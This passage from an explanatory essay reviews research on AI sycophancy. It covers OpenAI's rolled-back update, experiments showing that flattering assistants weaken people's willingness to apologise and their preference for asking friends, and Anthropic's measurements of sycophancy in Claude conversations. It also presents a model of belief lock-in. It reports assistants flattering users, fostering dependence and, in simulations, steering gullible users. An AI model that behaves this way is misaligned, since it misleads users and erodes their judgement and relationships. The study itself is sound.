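The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other measures, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings. The model was therefore likely to do well. A test for flattery needs a measure that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the assistant sticks to a correct answer when a user objects.

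OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even if A/B tests look good, and to give expert testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would base training more heavily on long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret flattering advice. But if months of agreement make Marta less tolerant of criticism, training on long-term satisfaction could reward the assistant for changing her, as it can reward a recommender for changing a feed's users.

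The episode is evidence from a real product that adding users' ratings to training can contribute to sycophancy. It doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI did not report results from removing one change at a time. It also doesn't show the full feedback loop, because the company withdrew the update within days, before any users it had changed could have much influence on a successor's training.

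### Experiments on people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattering answers change people. They first measured how common such answers are. Across 11 leading models, assistants endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

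In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. Half talked to an assistant that approved of what they had done, and half to one that disapproved. Afterwards, those with the approving assistant rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its answers higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

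In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a single reply, with similar results. Participants trusted the reply less when told that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much. Labelling replies as AI-written may therefore not be enough to protect people. A warm, human-like tone did not change the effects on judgement either.

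These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people being told they were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral assistant, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, those who used the flattering assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different things, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that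 some of the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving answers comes from the disapproval, or that neutral answers also reassure people.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Some used no assistant, and the rest had 12 conversations with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about unwise things participants had done or were considering in their personal lives, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The researchers chose these topics because flattery was most likely to matter there, so the effects might be smaller in everyday use.

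People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. In recommender terms, this is an induced preference shift, though it concerns whom people want to ask for advice rather than what they want to watch.

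The flattering assistant also left people slightly less satisfied with their social lives (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seem less understanding to someone whose assistant always makes them feel understood. Their analysis supports this, since satisfaction was lower mainly when people felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by friends and family.

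Several feared effects did not appear. The flattering assistant did not make people less willing to admit they might be wrong, make them rate themselves more highly compared with the average person, or make them feel less understood by other people. The effects that did appear were all small, and nobody knows whether they would grow or level off over a year.

People also felt increasingly understood by the flattering assistant over the weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Its answers could not have become more personal, so people must have changed in how they responded to it. If they had been rating its answers, a firm might well have concluded that the assistant was improving.

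Neither team measured whether people return to a flattering assistant of their own accord. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to complete their sessions. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

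This is a problem for another remedy OpenAI announced, which was to let users choose among several personalities. Many would presumably choose the flattering one. The remedy could also start the loop without any ratings. Suppose a firm made flattery the default because 54.6% of users preferred it, and a tenth of the others got used to it over the next year and came to prefer it too. In its next survey, the firm would find that 59.1% preferred flattery, and it might take the increase as proof that it had chosen well.

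Features other than flattery might also make people depend on an assistant. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised experiment in 2025. They varied the type of conversation and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging one. Both influenced emotional dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were more likely to become dependent on it.

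### Sycophancy and approval in real conversations

Firms can also look for sycophancy in users' real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier labeled Claude's answers sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

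Users can also push an assistant towards flattery within a single conversation, before any retraining. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which people objected to its answers, and in 9% of the others. People objected most often about relationships, where Claude usually hears only one side of the story. An objection therefore works a little like a skipped video on a feed, except that the next answer can change at once. (The figures don't prove that objections cause flattery, since people may object more in conversations where a frank answer is difficult anyway.)

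In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might weaken people's control over their own lives. Examples included confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passing firm moral judgement on someone who wasn't there, and writing entire personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At a rate of one in 2,000, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 50,000 severe cases daily.

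Sharma and colleagues also found that the potential for such harm had become more common over time, and that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The higher ratings are the closest evidence here that the incentive Williams and colleagues built into their simulation exists in real use. A firm that trained on those ratings without correcting for this would reward the conversations with the most potential for harm. But the higher ratings are a correlation, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The increase over time could have come from changes in the model, in who uses Claude, or in what they ask about.

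Anthropic used what it had learned to train its next models. It invented conversations in which users discussed relationships and pushed back, had the model write two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. These grades did not depend on whether a user was pleased. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other topics.

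Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because many other things also change between models. It also used language models to grade the answers. The graders used by Williams and colleagues detected open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering, and Anthropic's could have a similar weakness.

Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked otherwise. Real conversations are therefore evidence of how often an assistant flatters and how users rate it, while the evidence that flattery changes people's judgement comes from experiments with paid participants. Targeting of the most gullible users has so far been found only in simulations.

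### One assistant and a whole population

An assistant with hundreds of millions of users might also spread beliefs among people who never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues model this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). By "lock-in" they mean that a belief becomes irreversibly entrenched. In their model, people and an AI estimate some unknown quantity and revise their estimates in response to one another. What happens depends on whether

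(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

is greater than 1. N is the number of participants, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much people trust the AI and how much the AI trusts them. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of several values. At 0.9, the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0 it still tended towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in every simulation.

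The threshold is easiest to understand with a single assistant that serves 1,000 people. Suppose the assistant gives what each person says a weight of 0.01, and each person gives what the assistant says a weight of 0.1. One person's mistaken hunch then adds 0.01 to the assistant's view, which adds 0.001 to the view of each of the 1,000 people. These additions total 1, so the hunch returns to the group at full strength, and people repeat it to the assistant as if it were new evidence. If either weight were slightly higher, the hunch would grow with every round and eventually outweigh what people have observed for themselves.

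If the weights did not depend on audience size, the formula would imply that a very large assistant almost always causes lock-in. With 500 million users, weights of 0.0001 in both directions give a product of 5. But the weight that an assistant gives to each person would probably shrink as its audience grew, because each person would supply a smaller share of its training data. If that weight were 1 divided by the number of users, the product would equal people's trust in the assistant, which is below 1 unless they trust it completely.

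The model concerns beliefs about facts, not tastes, and its result comes from simulation. It also assumes that people's views feed back into the assistant, which depends on developers' decisions. A firm that trains on its users' conversations and ratings allows this feedback, but it could weaken the effect by giving more weight to evidence that doesn't come from people who have already asked the assistant.
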